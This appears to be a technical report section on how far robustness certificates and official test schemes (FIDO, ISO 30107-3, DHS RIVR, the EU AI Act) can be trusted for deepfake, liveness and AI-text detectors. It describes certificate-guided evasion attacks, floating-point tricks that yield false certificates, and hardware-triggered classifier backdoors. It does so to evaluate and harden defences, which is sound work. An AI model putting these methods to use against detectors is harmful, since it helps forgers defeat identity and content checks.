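The reply works well for a social media account with hundreds of posts. It is weaker for a single essay, because its sentences are not independent and there may not be enough of them. The trait to look for also has to be known, and all the texts have to come from the same source, which isn't the case if a person writes some of them. If a paraphraser removed every difference between the two kinds of text, TV would be 0 however many samples the detector had. No paraphraser is known to do that, but an attacker only has to lower TV until detection requires more texts than the detector will ever receive.

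## What does a certificate leave unproved?

A certificate guarantees that a detector's verdict on one input won't change as long as the attacker stays within a stated limit, but not that the verdict is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that users will mistake a stable verdict for a correct one so easily that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

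### A stable verdict can be wrong

One example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer for 75% of the noisy copies of any image. In randomized smoothing, the certified radius depends only on the size of the majority and the noise level, so at a noise level of 0.5 every image gets a radius of about 0.34. If the constant answer is "genuine", every forgery is labeled genuine and gets the same certified radius.

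Researchers would notice this at once because they know the correct labels of their test images and would measure a certified accuracy of zero on the synthetic ones. But a platform that checks new uploads has no labels, only a verdict and a radius, and these can be the same for a genuine photograph and for a forgery misjudged as genuine.

An attacker can produce such a forgery on purpose. In the earlier example of a detector with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a synthetic image that scored 0.9 had a certified radius of 0.4. Suppose an attacker finds an alteration of size 0.8 that lowers the score to 0.1. The detector passes the altered image, which also has a certified radius of 0.4. Both certificates are valid, since no change smaller than 0.4 alters either verdict and the attacker's change was larger. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presented attacks of this type,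 designed to produce both a wrong label and a convincing certificate. It notes that they do not invalidate the certificates, but warns against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a defence of this research, proves that certificates exclude successful attacks if the attacker's change is no larger than the certified radius. The original image then lies inside the certified region around the altered one, so the detector would have given both the same verdict. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but object that the verdict on the original may also have been wrong, and that a certificate can't show whether the change was within the radius.

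Both sides are right, and checking certificates during use still has a practical benefit. If a service accepts only images with a certified radius of at least $r$, and the detector would have flagged the unaltered forgery with the same radius, the attacker has to change the image by at least $2r$ (0.8 in the example above), because two certified regions with different verdicts can't overlap.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

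A certificate also tells an attacker where not to search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack on this idea. It has two stages:

1. The attacker starts from the original image and makes each step slightly longer than the certified radius, because no shorter step can change the verdict.
2. Once an altered image has the wrong verdict, the attacker uses that image's own certificate. If its radius is 0.6, every image within 0.6 of it has the wrong verdict too, so the attacker can move almost 0.6 back towards the original and repeat the process.

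The second stage makes the alteration smaller and therefore harder to notice. The attack found minimal alterations 74% more often than comparable attacks, and their median size was more than 10% smaller. The attack doesn't break any guarantee, because all the successful alterations lie outside the original image's certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that developers should keep certificates confidential. This makes sense for a service that outsiders can only query, because the service has no reason to show the radius with each verdict. But attackers who have the detector can calculate the certificates themselves, so secrecy doesn't protect against the fully informed attacker that Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming. Developers can use the same attack to test their certificates. The smallest successful alteration the attack finds is an upper limit on the true distance to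 a different verdict, so comparing it with the certified radius shows the most by which the certificate could understate that distance.

### The certified radius and the benchmark's budget

The smallest budget in RAID-Image lets an attacker shift every colour value by 8 of 255 steps. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so the $L_2$ size of this change is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{196{,}608} \approx 13.9.$$

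Researchers usually certify photographs at radii of about 1 to 2.

Cullen and colleagues show that, for an image with $d$ values, an $L_2$ certificate of radius $r$ covers an equal change to every value only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$. A radius of 2 therefore covers little more than one colour step per value, as noted earlier. An attacker who changes only some of the values can shift about 4,000 of them, or 2%, by 8 steps each before leaving that radius.

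A certificate for an $L_\infty$ budget has the opposite gap, so neither certificate covers every change that the other does. If the $L_\infty$ certificate covers changes of up to 8 steps in every value, an attacker can still get outside it by changing a single value by 9 steps, an $L_2$ distance of only 0.035.

Adding more noise will not raise smoothing's certified radius to 13.9. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same verdict, the radius is only about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. Reaching 13.9 would take a standard deviation of more than 3.6, and since colour values run from 0 to 1, that much noise would hide almost all of the picture.

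A detector could therefore have a certified accuracy of 60% at an $L_2$ radius of 1 but an accuracy of only 5% under attack at 8/255. The certificates would still be valid, but they wouldn't make the benchmark failure less serious. To compare the two accuracies, a tester has to use the same budget for both, for example by limiting the attacks to an $L_2$ size of 1.

Ordinary processing can also change an image by more than the certified radius. If recompression changes the colour values of this image by a typical 3 steps each, the total $L_2$ change is about 5.2. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotations and shifts either, as was the case for watermarked images.

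Rotations can have their own certificate. According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, researchers have described rotations by their angle and limited that angle instead of the colour values. Paraphrases are much harder to certify, because a proof needs an exact definition of which texts count as permitted changes. A second model could judge whether two texts mean the same, but the attacker could fool that model too. The paper makes this argument about images, and it seems at least as strong for text.

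### New inputs and retrained detectors

Certified accuracy describes the test inputs, so it can only be an estimate for new ones. If the test inputs are a random sample of $n$ from the same source as the new ones, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

$$\text{certified accuracy on new inputs} \;\ge\; \text{measured certified accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

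with a confidence of $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, the last term is 12 percentage points for 100 test inputs, 5.5 for 500 and 1.2 for 10,000. A measured 64.4% on 500 images therefore supports a claim of about 59%. Even that claim lapses when a new generator appears, because the new images no longer come from the same source.

A detector that calculates a certificate for each new input during use avoids this estimate, but it still has to handle inputs that don't get one. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* points out that an attacker can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful. For instance, if the service sends uncertified faces to human examiners, an attacker could overwhelm the examiners with borderline images.

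Retraining a network can change its certified accuracy drastically even when its ordinary accuracy barely changes. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, varying only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Their accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.007, less than two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

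For ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the budget. Le and Cao compare these figures with the 2 to 10 point gains in certified robustness that 11 papers claim. None of those papers reports a confidence interval.

That comparison is probably too harsh. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while many of the methods in the comparison train networks specifically for certification, which may make the results more stable. They also chose budgets where certified accuracy falls steeply, so small differences between networks have large effects. Their study is preliminary, with one architecture and 100 inputs per network.

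Each certificate applies to a particular network, so the variation doesn't invalidate any of them. But a developer can't assume that a retrained network has the same certified accuracy as the previous version. It also isn't safe to train ten networks and report the best result. Le and Cao split their 100 inputs into two halves and compared how the networks did on each. For digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, although this may be partly noise, since each half had only 50 inputs. A developer who wants to keep the best of ten networks should certify it again on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

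### Does certification cost resistance to larger attacks?

A detector with better certificates may be worse against attacks outside the certified budget. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, tested both kinds of defence on medical images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Defence | Certificate | Chest X-rays, 8/255 | Chest X-rays, 16/255 | Skin images, 8/255 |
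|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images | No | 74.2% | 64.1% | 54.2% |
| CTRW (random changes to the network's parameters) | No | 84.5% | 72.6% | 63.3% |
| DRS (smoothing) | Yes | 71.6% | 61.9% | 51.6% |
| ARS (smoothing) | Yes | 72.8% | 62.8% | 52.7% |
| HyCAS (their own method) | Claimed | 86.9% | 74.4% | 65.8% |

On these tests, smoothing did about as well as ordinary training on attacked images, with differences smaller than the spread between runs, and scored about 10 to 13 points below CTRW. But Dhar and colleagues note that attacks that average over a network's internal randomness have often broken uncertified defences of this type, so part of CTRW's lead may be due to a weak attack. De Palma's teacher and student networks give a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture. At 8/255, training for certification lowered their accuracy under attack from 41.6% to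 36.8%.

Dhar and colleagues' graph doesn't establish the trade-off they describe, in which robustness to attacks "inevitably contracts" as the certified radius grows. It plots certified accuracy at growing radii and accuracy under growing attacks, and both fall for any detector as the test gets harder. In fact, they report that raising the noise level from 0.25 to 0.50 extended both kinds of robustness at large budgets. On ImageNet, this change raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 5.4% to 24.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 72.3% to 69.2%.

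HyCAS beat the other defences in all of these tests, but its certificates are doubtful. The proof shows that one block of the network can at most double a change in its input, and then claims the same limit for any stack of blocks. That does not follow, because the limits of successive blocks multiply. A reader who sees only the certified radius can't detect this error. The comparison with ordinary smoothing is also doubtful. For a noise level of 0.5 and a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the study lists ordinary smoothing's certified accuracy as zero, but the original 2019 results gave 37%.

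### Rounding errors

Most proofs are about a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. In the 64-bit format, the result is 1.

Rounding errors can make a certifier approve inputs it should not. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a tiny network with extremely small weights that sorts numbers into positive and negative. An earlier certifier, by Leino and colleagues, rounded the network's Lipschitz constant to zero. A constant of zero implies that no change to the input can alter the verdict, so the certifier would approve an input just above zero for any budget. The correct limit was about $7 \times 10^{-12}$.

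A certifier that calculates exactly makes no rounding errors, but the network it certifies still does. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a formally verified certifier of this kind. On three normally trained image classifiers, he searched around every certified test image at the usual budgets and found none. False certificates existed for specially constructed images, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

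Murray then acted as a dishonest developer. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, the two steps practically cancel out. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a difference of 0.02 between two values can vanish in the first step and stay lost after the second. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the budget that the network classified differently. The same trick produced 204 false certificates for pictures of clothing and 370 for small colour photographs (7.9% of the photographs certified). These are minimum figures because the search could have missed some.

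A certifier can avoid this problem by calculating how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere within the budget, and requiring that much extra margin. Murray's certifier does this in milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false. It certified only slightly fewer images on most of the networks he tested. The drop was larger for the colour photographs, but extra measurements before release recovered most of it. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the program that runs the certification is unverified.

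Hardware can also trigger a backdoor. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave a digit classifier small hidden components that react to arithmetic precision or to the order in which the machine adds numbers. One of their networks was right 98.11% of the time when a graphics processor handled ten images at once, but only 0.11% when the same processor handled them one at a time. Szász and colleagues then ran well-known verifiers, including a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, on the manipulated networks. Every verifier found the easiest addition-order backdoor, but all of them missed the hardest one and the precision backdoor.

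A valid certificate can rule out a backdoor that an attacker triggers with a small change to the input, but only if it covers the network as it actually runs. Szász and colleagues therefore want verifiers to model the machine that will run the network, including its precision and order of operations. They don't offer a finished method, and they expect the problem to require too much computation without strong assumptions about the machine.

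Murray's search suggests that rounding is a minor risk for developers who certify their own detector. Buyers have much more reason to worry about it if they receive a network and its certificates from a supplier they don't trust.

### The case for certification

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues mainly that certificates end the cycle of attack and repair. Researchers have broken dozens of published defences that had survived their inventors' attacks, and a new attack can always lower a detector's accuracy under attack. A correct certificate covers every change within its budget, including changes nobody has thought of yet. The objections above do not undermine this guarantee. Attackers can still go outside the budget or exploit a mistake in the proof or the arithmetic, but they cannot defeat a correct certificate by searching more cleverly within the budget.

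Robustness to small changes is also defended as a minimal requirement. If a barely visible change can fool a detector, the detector is unfit for any use in which attackers can make such changes, however well it handles rotations. This is a good reply to the complaint that the budgets are unrealistic, since a minimal requirement doesn't have to describe every attacker. But a valid certificate shows only that the detector has met the minimum for the input that was certified. A detector can also be robust without a certificate, so the lack of one doesn't prove that it fails the requirement.

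The defence's third argument is that accuracy, robustness and certification need not conflict. If any two inputs with different correct labels are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, some function classifies every input correctly and can be certified at budget $\epsilon$ with a simple Lipschitz calculation. The argument relies on the claim that standard image collections meet this condition, which is plausible for cats and dogs. It doesn't imply that such a function is easy to learn.

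Several kinds of detector may not meet this requirement. A person and a language model can write exactly the same short answer, so the distance between a human text and a machine text can be zero. An invisible watermark must change an image only slightly, so the marked and unmarked versions are close together. If a watermark shifts every value of a 128 by 128 pixel image by 2 steps, the two versions are about 1.74 apart. No detector can classify both correctly and certify both at a radius above half that distance, or 0.87. Better training can't remove this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

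The defence does not address the worry about false confidence, which concerns how people respond to certificates. Cullen and colleagues fear that organisations will neglect other protections once they hear the word "guarantee". They base this on experience with privacy guarantees but present no evidence of how buyers treat robustness certificates, so the danger is plausible but unmeasured. They also concede that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement.

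Many of their proposals would be useful even if nobody were misled. They want developers to treat the radius as one signal among several in a risk assessment and to restrict access to it. They ask researchers to compare different methods' computing time and memory use. VNN-COMP does this for verifiers but not for smoothing or Lipschitz networks. They also call for certificates that cover several kinds of change, tests on data from real applications, and open, audited code.

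Perhaps the most useful proposal is to compare the certified radius with other distances between inputs. A radius of 2 means little to a buyer who doesn't know how far apart the inputs usually are, since the images within that distance of a given image could be none of the others in a collection or nearly all of them. For a detector, the developer could report the $L_2$ size of a typical recompression, a one-pixel shift and the attacks in a benchmark next to the certified radius.

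## How do official testing schemes approve detectors?

When a vendor advertises a certified detector, the certificate usually means that a laboratory attacked the product in a prescribed way, and that an official body or industry association approved it because few enough attacks succeeded. This kind of conformity certification is in effect an attack benchmark with a pass mark, and the certificate is almost never a mathematical proof.

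Official testing is most developed for liveness detection, which distinguishes a living person in front of a sensor from a photograph, a mask or a video. Testers call holding such an object up to the sensor a presentation attack.

### What the ISO standard measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness detectors, defines how to count errors and what to report, but sets no pass mark. Testers group attacks by the method used to make the fake, so paper masks are one type and photographs from a particular printer are another. They calculate the error rate for each type separately because an average over all types could hide one that nearly always works, and an attacker would choose that one.

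The standard has one error rate for the liveness detector and another for the complete system. Suppose a laboratory presents 100 masks. The liveness detector classifies 20 of them as living people, and the face matcher then accepts six of those 20 as the person they imitate. The liveness detector's attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is 20%. The system's impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is 6%, because it counts only attacks that get past both the detector and the matcher. A buyer who combines the same liveness detector with a more lenient matcher could see many more attacks succeed.

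### How much work the attacker may do

Liveness tests limit how much work an attacker may put in, whereas a perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change an input. The tests measure this work with a rating called attack potential, which comes from Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. The rating takes into account the attacker's time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it, and the difficulty of obtaining the victim's face or fingerprint. The full method scores devising an attack separately from carrying it out.

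The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) reduce this to three levels. FIDO is an industry association that sets standards for logging in and certifies products. It assumes that any attacker can buy the product and study it, so the levels depend on the remaining factors:

| Level | Time | Expertise | Examples for faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Printed photo, photo on a phone, cheap deepfake made from one photo |
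| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Paper mask, video of the victim, cheap deepfake made from several photos or a video |
| C | More than a week | Expert | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, deepfake from more sophisticated tools |

One factor is enough to move an attack up a level, so a mask that takes an afternoon to make but needs an expert counts as Level C.

FIDO's laboratories test only Levels A and B, so a certificate is not evidence that a product can stop a silicone mask, though it may well do so. The levels are FIDO's own simplification, so a claim that a product "passed Level 2" means little unless the vendor names the scheme.

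### FIDO's test for online identity checks

FIDO certifies systems that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the requirements as the active one. The attack test has six steps:

1. The laboratory recruits 15 people of different ages and genders and enrols them with their own documents.
2. It chooses six Level A and eight Level B attack types. It must tailor four of the Level B types to the technology of the product under test.
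3. It gives the vendor the recipes and materials well before the test.
4. It makes one fake of each type for each person, 210 in all.
5. It checks that the fakes work, for example by trying them on a system without liveness detection.
6. It presents each fake ten times, which makes 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total.

The vendor sets the threshold but must keep it the same for the whole evaluation, so it can't use a strict threshold against the masks and a lenient one for genuine users. Most of the academic studies described so far have no such safeguard, and many report only AUROC.

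| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, each type | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Successful attacks, all types together | At most 4% | At most 4% |
| People in the tests without attacks | 25 | 100 |
| Genuine users rejected | Under 7% | Under 7%, or under 5% if the system receives the document's photo electronically |
| Strangers accepted who make no effort to deceive | Under 1% | Under 1 in 3,000 |

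The requirements for attacks are identical at both levels. A Level 2 certificate is better evidence that the system makes few ordinary mistakes, but it is no better evidence that the system resists masks or deepfakes. (FIDO's separate programme for the biometric sensors in phones and similar devices does distinguish, with a limit of 15% at its lower levels and 7% at its higher ones.)

Version 5.0 requires Level 2 tests to include more people and sets lower limits for both ordinary error rates, to match NIST's digital identity guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). These changes will make the two levels differ more in convenience and accuracy, but the article mentions no change to the limits on successful attacks.

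### What does the 7% limit prove?

With 150 attempts per type, a limit of 7% allows ten successes. If a share $p$ of all attempts with one type of fake would succeed, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the product passes for that type is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{150}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{150-k}.$$

| True success rate of the attack | Chance of passing for this type |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99% |
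| 5% | 87% |
| 7% | 52% |
| 10% | 11% |

A product slightly worse than the limit for a single type can thus pass by luck. A product that is mediocre against every type is much less likely to pass, because of the 4% limit on the total. If 5% of attempts succeeded with every type, the product would have at most about a 2% chance of passing. If 3% succeeded with every type, it would have about a 90% chance. FIDO therefore expects vendors to aim well below the limits.

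If exactly ten of 150 attempts succeed, one can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 11%. Even that is optimistic, because the attempts use just 15 masks, and a mask that fools the system once will probably fool it again. In the extreme case where each mask always works or never does, the test amounts to 15 trials, and a product passes with one working mask. The upper limit on the true rate is then about 28%.

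FIDO is stricter about ordinary errors than about attacks. For genuine users and strangers, the upper bound of an 80% confidence interval has to be below the limit, while for attacks FIDO checks only the raw count. If the stricter rule applied to attacks, a product could allow only seven successes per attack type instead of ten. But 80% confidence is also a low standard. If a system rejects none of 25 genuine users, FIDO calculates an upper bound of 6.4%, just within the 7% allowed at Level 1. At the usual 95% confidence, the upper bound would be about 11%.

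An attacker can also try more than once, because FIDO lets a certified system allow up to five verification attempts in use. Suppose the best type of fake succeeds 6.7% of the time, the highest rate that passes certification. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 29%. If success depends entirely on the quality of the mask, retrying with the same mask doesn't help, and the chance stays at 6.7%. The true figure is presumably in between, so a bank that relies on the certificate should plan for more than 6.7%.

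### Fake video that never passes through a camera

An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a deepfake directly into the data stream. Ordinary liveness tests don't cover these injection attacks. According to Biometric Update, Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics told FIDO's Authenticate 2026 conference that they can happen in the camera feed, inside the app, or between the app and the server that makes the decision. He listed six methods, including virtual cameras, video capture cards and programs that imitate a phone, though he said those programs mostly fail. Vendors also disagree about which parts of this chain are their responsibility, so a system with a certified component may still have parts that nobody has tested.

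Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher who spoke at the same session, described a defence that doesn't depend on finding faults in the deepfake. The phone's screen shows shapes in random order, and the system looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. The attacker's software would have to add the right reflection in real time without knowing which shape comes next.

The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification* page is misleading about injection attacks. It lists them among the threats that the certification "includes testing for". Under version 4.1 of the requirements, however, the vendor only has to document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation without having to inject a video. FIDO notes that future versions may include penetration testing.

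The European standards body CEN has published a specification for testing such attacks, CEN/TS 18099, and ISO has taken up the subject for an international standard. iProov (2025), a vendor of face verification, reports that it passed a CEN/TS 18099 test at "Level 4 (High)", which Ingenium completed in September 2025. The company's own announcement gives no number of attempts or error rate. Still, this kind of test addresses a threat that FIDO certification barely covers, so a buyer worried about deepfakes should ask for both a FIDO certificate and a CEN/TS 18099 test result.

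### The US government's rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) at the Maryland Test Facility. The 2025 rally had separate tracks for checking identity documents, matching selfies to documents and detecting liveness. The liveness track covered six active systems, which prompt the user to do something such as turn their head, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the images.

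The results varied widely, and only one of the 12 passive systems met the rally's threshold for attack errors, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, reports that the median liveness system caught 53% of attacks of the most successful type.

That is far above FIDO's limit of 7%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The rally tested the liveness detector alone, whereas FIDO counts an attack as successful only if it also fools the face matcher. The two tests also used different types of attack. Still, the gap is large enough that buyers shouldn't assume a typical product would do as well as a FIDO certificate suggests.

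To succeed in the rally, a system had to stop attacks without rejecting too many genuine users. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the active system from the vendor Identy.io let no attacks through, the best result of all 18. But one system with no attack errors rejected 6% of genuine users, above the 5% threshold. Such a system could probably meet both thresholds with a slightly more lenient setting, though it would need retesting to make sure.

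Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* reports that DHS has set benchmarks for the second rally, RIVR-2, covering documents, selfie matching, liveness and a new category, deepfake detection. The document track will add passports and a broader range of driver's licences, including more sophisticated forgeries. From November 2026, DHS will ask organisations for examples of real deepfake attacks and how the attackers made them. It will start accepting liveness and deepfake detectors in December, so there are no results for them yet.

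Collecting attacks from the organisations that face them should make the test more realistic than having a laboratory invent them all. But the attackers still don't adapt to the detectors being tested, because they made their deepfakes to fool other systems. When DHS announced the deepfake category, it had not published the protocol, and it was unclear whether the test would include injected video.

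### Programmes for deepfakes and watermarks

There is no comparable established certificate for detectors that examine images and recordings outside identity checks. Governments have started building tests for these detectors, but most of the tests have no pass mark.

In February 2026, the UK government announced in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* that it was developing a framework with Microsoft, other technology companies and academics to evaluate all types of deepfake detectors. The framework will test detectors against threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation to find out where they fail. The government then intends to use it to set expectations for industry. The announcement does not give error limits or sample sizes, or describe the attackers, so the standard was still a plan at that stage.

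The government had also funded a four-day Deepfake Detection Challenge the week before, hosted by Microsoft. More than 350 participants, including Interpol, had to tell real, fake and partly manipulated recordings apart in scenarios such as election security and organised crime. An exercise like this can show which kinds of case are difficult, but to serve as an approval test for a particular detector, it would also have to measure that detector's errors under fixed conditions.

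The US government's AI Action Plan recommends that NIST consider turning its forensic deepfake evaluation into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark. NIST is working on guidance that would train forensic examiners to test their tools themselves. An examiner would define a specific question, such as whether someone has swapped a face, and collect genuine and manipulated material that resembles real casework, including low-quality surveillance footage. A "Challenge Kit" with sample data and scoring software is meant to teach examiners how to run these tests.

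This approach has advantages over a single national test. A police laboratory that builds its own test set can match it to the evidence it receives, and developers can't train on material they have never seen. But results from different laboratories will be hard to compare, and a small laboratory may not have enough genuine recordings to measure a low false-positive rate.

The guidance also relies on AUROC. This is a serious weakness for court use, because a judge needs to know how often the tool flags genuine recordings at the setting the examiner used.

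In a related NIST project, *GenAI: Deepfakes 2026*, NIST selects synthetic images, applies adversarial attacks to them while keeping them realistic to human eyes, and makes further fakes by swapping faces and bodies. It then checks the fakes with face verification systems. Biometric Update reports that Schuckers's laboratory looked at existing deepfake datasets and found that most of the fakes didn't match the person they were supposed to show. A detector that catches such fakes may not have been tested on any that would get past a face matcher. NIST's description doesn't specify whether the attacks are adjusted to each detector under test.

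NIST also has a 2026 image watermark challenge, scheduled to launch in October, that evaluates both embedding and detection. NIST announced the challenge before releasing its evaluation plan, so the attacks that the watermarks must survive had not yet been specified. The challenge is part of a wider programme in which some teams generate content and others try to detect it. This is an adaptive test if the generator teams can see how detectors respond and try again, and a transfer test if they submit everything before the detectors run, as in the ImageCLEF contest.

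Of these schemes, FIDO's comes closest to requiring adaptive attacks, because the laboratory has to fit four of the 14 attack types to the product's technology. But the laboratory must only present each fake ten times and count the successes. It doesn't have to keep improving a fake until it works.

### What EU law and ISO standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. The article sets no perturbation budget, error rate or pass mark, but it calls on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

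Whether a detector is high-risk depends on its use:

- A deepfake detector that police use to judge the reliability of evidence probably is, because the Act lists that use.
- A system that schools use to detect cheating during tests is on the list too, but it is less clear whether this covers software that checks homework for machine-written text.
- A liveness detector that only helps confirm a person's claimed identity probably isn't, because the Act exempts that kind of verification from its list of high-risk biometric uses.
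- A malware scanner generally isn't, since the Act doesn't treat components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

Article 15 largely excludes the detectors with the most developed attack tests, and it covers some that have no established test. Its duties don't apply yet.

Article 50 is more relevant to watermarks. It requires providers of generators to mark synthetic output so that machines can recognise it, using methods that are robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. It doesn't specify how often a detector may miss the mark or find one where there is none.

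One family of international standards, ISO/IEC 24029, does include mathematical proofs of the robustness of neural networks. Its first part gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing robustness, and its second part describes how to use formal methods, which include bound propagation. Like the liveness standard, it describes methods without setting a required result. A developer could follow it correctly and prove only that the network is robust to tiny changes. Developers who claim to have used the standard therefore need to state the property they proved, the budget and the share of inputs certified.

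### What an official test adds to an academic benchmark

In official schemes, the tester attacks the finished product, which is their clearest advantage over benchmarks. A FIDO laboratory holds a physical mask in front of a camera, and the result depends on the camera, the liveness detector, the matcher and the threshold. A benchmark of image files would miss a weakness in any part that acts before the file is created. The laboratory also counts how many genuine users the product rejects at the same threshold, so a vendor can't pass by rejecting everyone.

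Independence from vendors is more limited. Under the FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Certification Process Overview*, the vendor chooses an accredited laboratory and works out the test plan with it. FIDO's secretariat has to approve the plan before testing and the laboratory's report afterwards. This is much better than a vendor's own test, although laboratories compete for vendors' business. Vendors also help write the rules. One of the editors of FIDO's requirements is from iProov, which has a FIDO face verification certificate. This is a reason to want other tests as well, though it isn't evidence of bias and the expertise may be hard to find elsewhere.

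The tests are also only partly secret. When a face verification product consists only of software, the laboratory has sole control of it during the test and can't share the test images with the vendor. But the vendor already knows the attack recipes, so it can practise on the same paper masks and printers and tune the product for them, just as developers can tune a text detector for a published set of alterations. The four tailored attack types reduce this problem only if the vendor learns of them too late to prepare, and FIDO requires the recipes "well in advance". Keeping a few recipes secret until the day of the test would be an easy improvement.

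Results from official schemes are often less open than those of an academic benchmark. Only the vendor may share FIDO's laboratory report, so a buyer may see the certificate without the error rates for each attack type. DHS published every result from its 2025 rally but not the vendors' names, and most of the vendors that identified themselves had done well. DHS plans to publish names from the third rally onwards.

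Private failures also weaken the statistical evidence behind a certificate. Suppose a product's only weakness is an attack type that succeeds 10% of the time, which gives the product an 11% chance of passing the test for that type. If the vendor can resubmit the same product for a new test after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 29%. The certificate would look the same as one earned on the first attempt. A scheme can prevent this by publishing the number of attempts or by requiring the vendor to fix a weakness before a retest.

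Unlike a published dataset, an official test can be updated on a schedule. The attack collections used in Common Criteria evaluations have version numbers, and Biometric iTC, the group that maintains them for biometrics, expects evaluators to use the newest version available when the evaluation starts. Freezing the version at that point is fair to the vendor, who needs a fixed target, but the test can be slightly out of date by the time the certificate is issued.

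FIDO's revisions show how much the version of its requirements matters. A 2018 draft allowed some attack types to succeed almost half the time, and the FIDO Alliance lowered the limit to 7% in 2020. It added deepfake videos to the lower attack levels only in 2023. It expects attacks to move down the levels as knowledge of them spreads, so a layman with an app may be able to make a deepfake in a year or two that takes an expert today. A product certified before an attack was added to the lower levels would not have been tested against it, even if its certificate were still valid.

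## What evidence is enough to put a detector into use?

A FIDO certificate is evidence that a face verification system stops most paper masks and cheap deepfakes. A bank that opens accounts online also needs to know, for example, how many of its own customers the system will reject and whether a forger can bypass the camera. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case. This is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment", in the definition *Ethical Assurance* (2021) uses.

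### From a claim to its evidence

An assurance case starts with one claim about one use, for example that a detector is good enough to choose which photos an insurer's investigators examine. An argument divides this claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until there is evidence for each. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that assumptions that need their own justification become side-claims. Suppose a detector flags 1% of the genuine photos in a test. This supports a sub-claim about false alarms only if those photos resemble the ones the insurer's customers send, which is a side-claim that also needs evidence.

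Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present AMLAS, a method for building such cases. In their running example, a car must obey stop signs, so the network that analyses its video must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one, and report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames. They ask for separate evidence that these requirements are adequate for safe driving, that the network meets them in ordinary conditions, and that it still meets them in rain, fog and glare.

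Fog doesn't search for the density at which a network fails, but a forger does. Anyone who applies AMLAS to a detector therefore has to replace the list of weather conditions with a threat model. The main sub-claims then need the following evidence:

| Sub-claim | Evidence that can support it | Main weakness of this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms are acceptable | FPR at the operating threshold, on recent genuine inputs from the intended users, including edited ones | Confirming a very low rate takes thousands of genuine inputs |
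| The detector resists copied attacks | A published attack benchmark, run at the same threshold | Developers may have tuned the detector to it |
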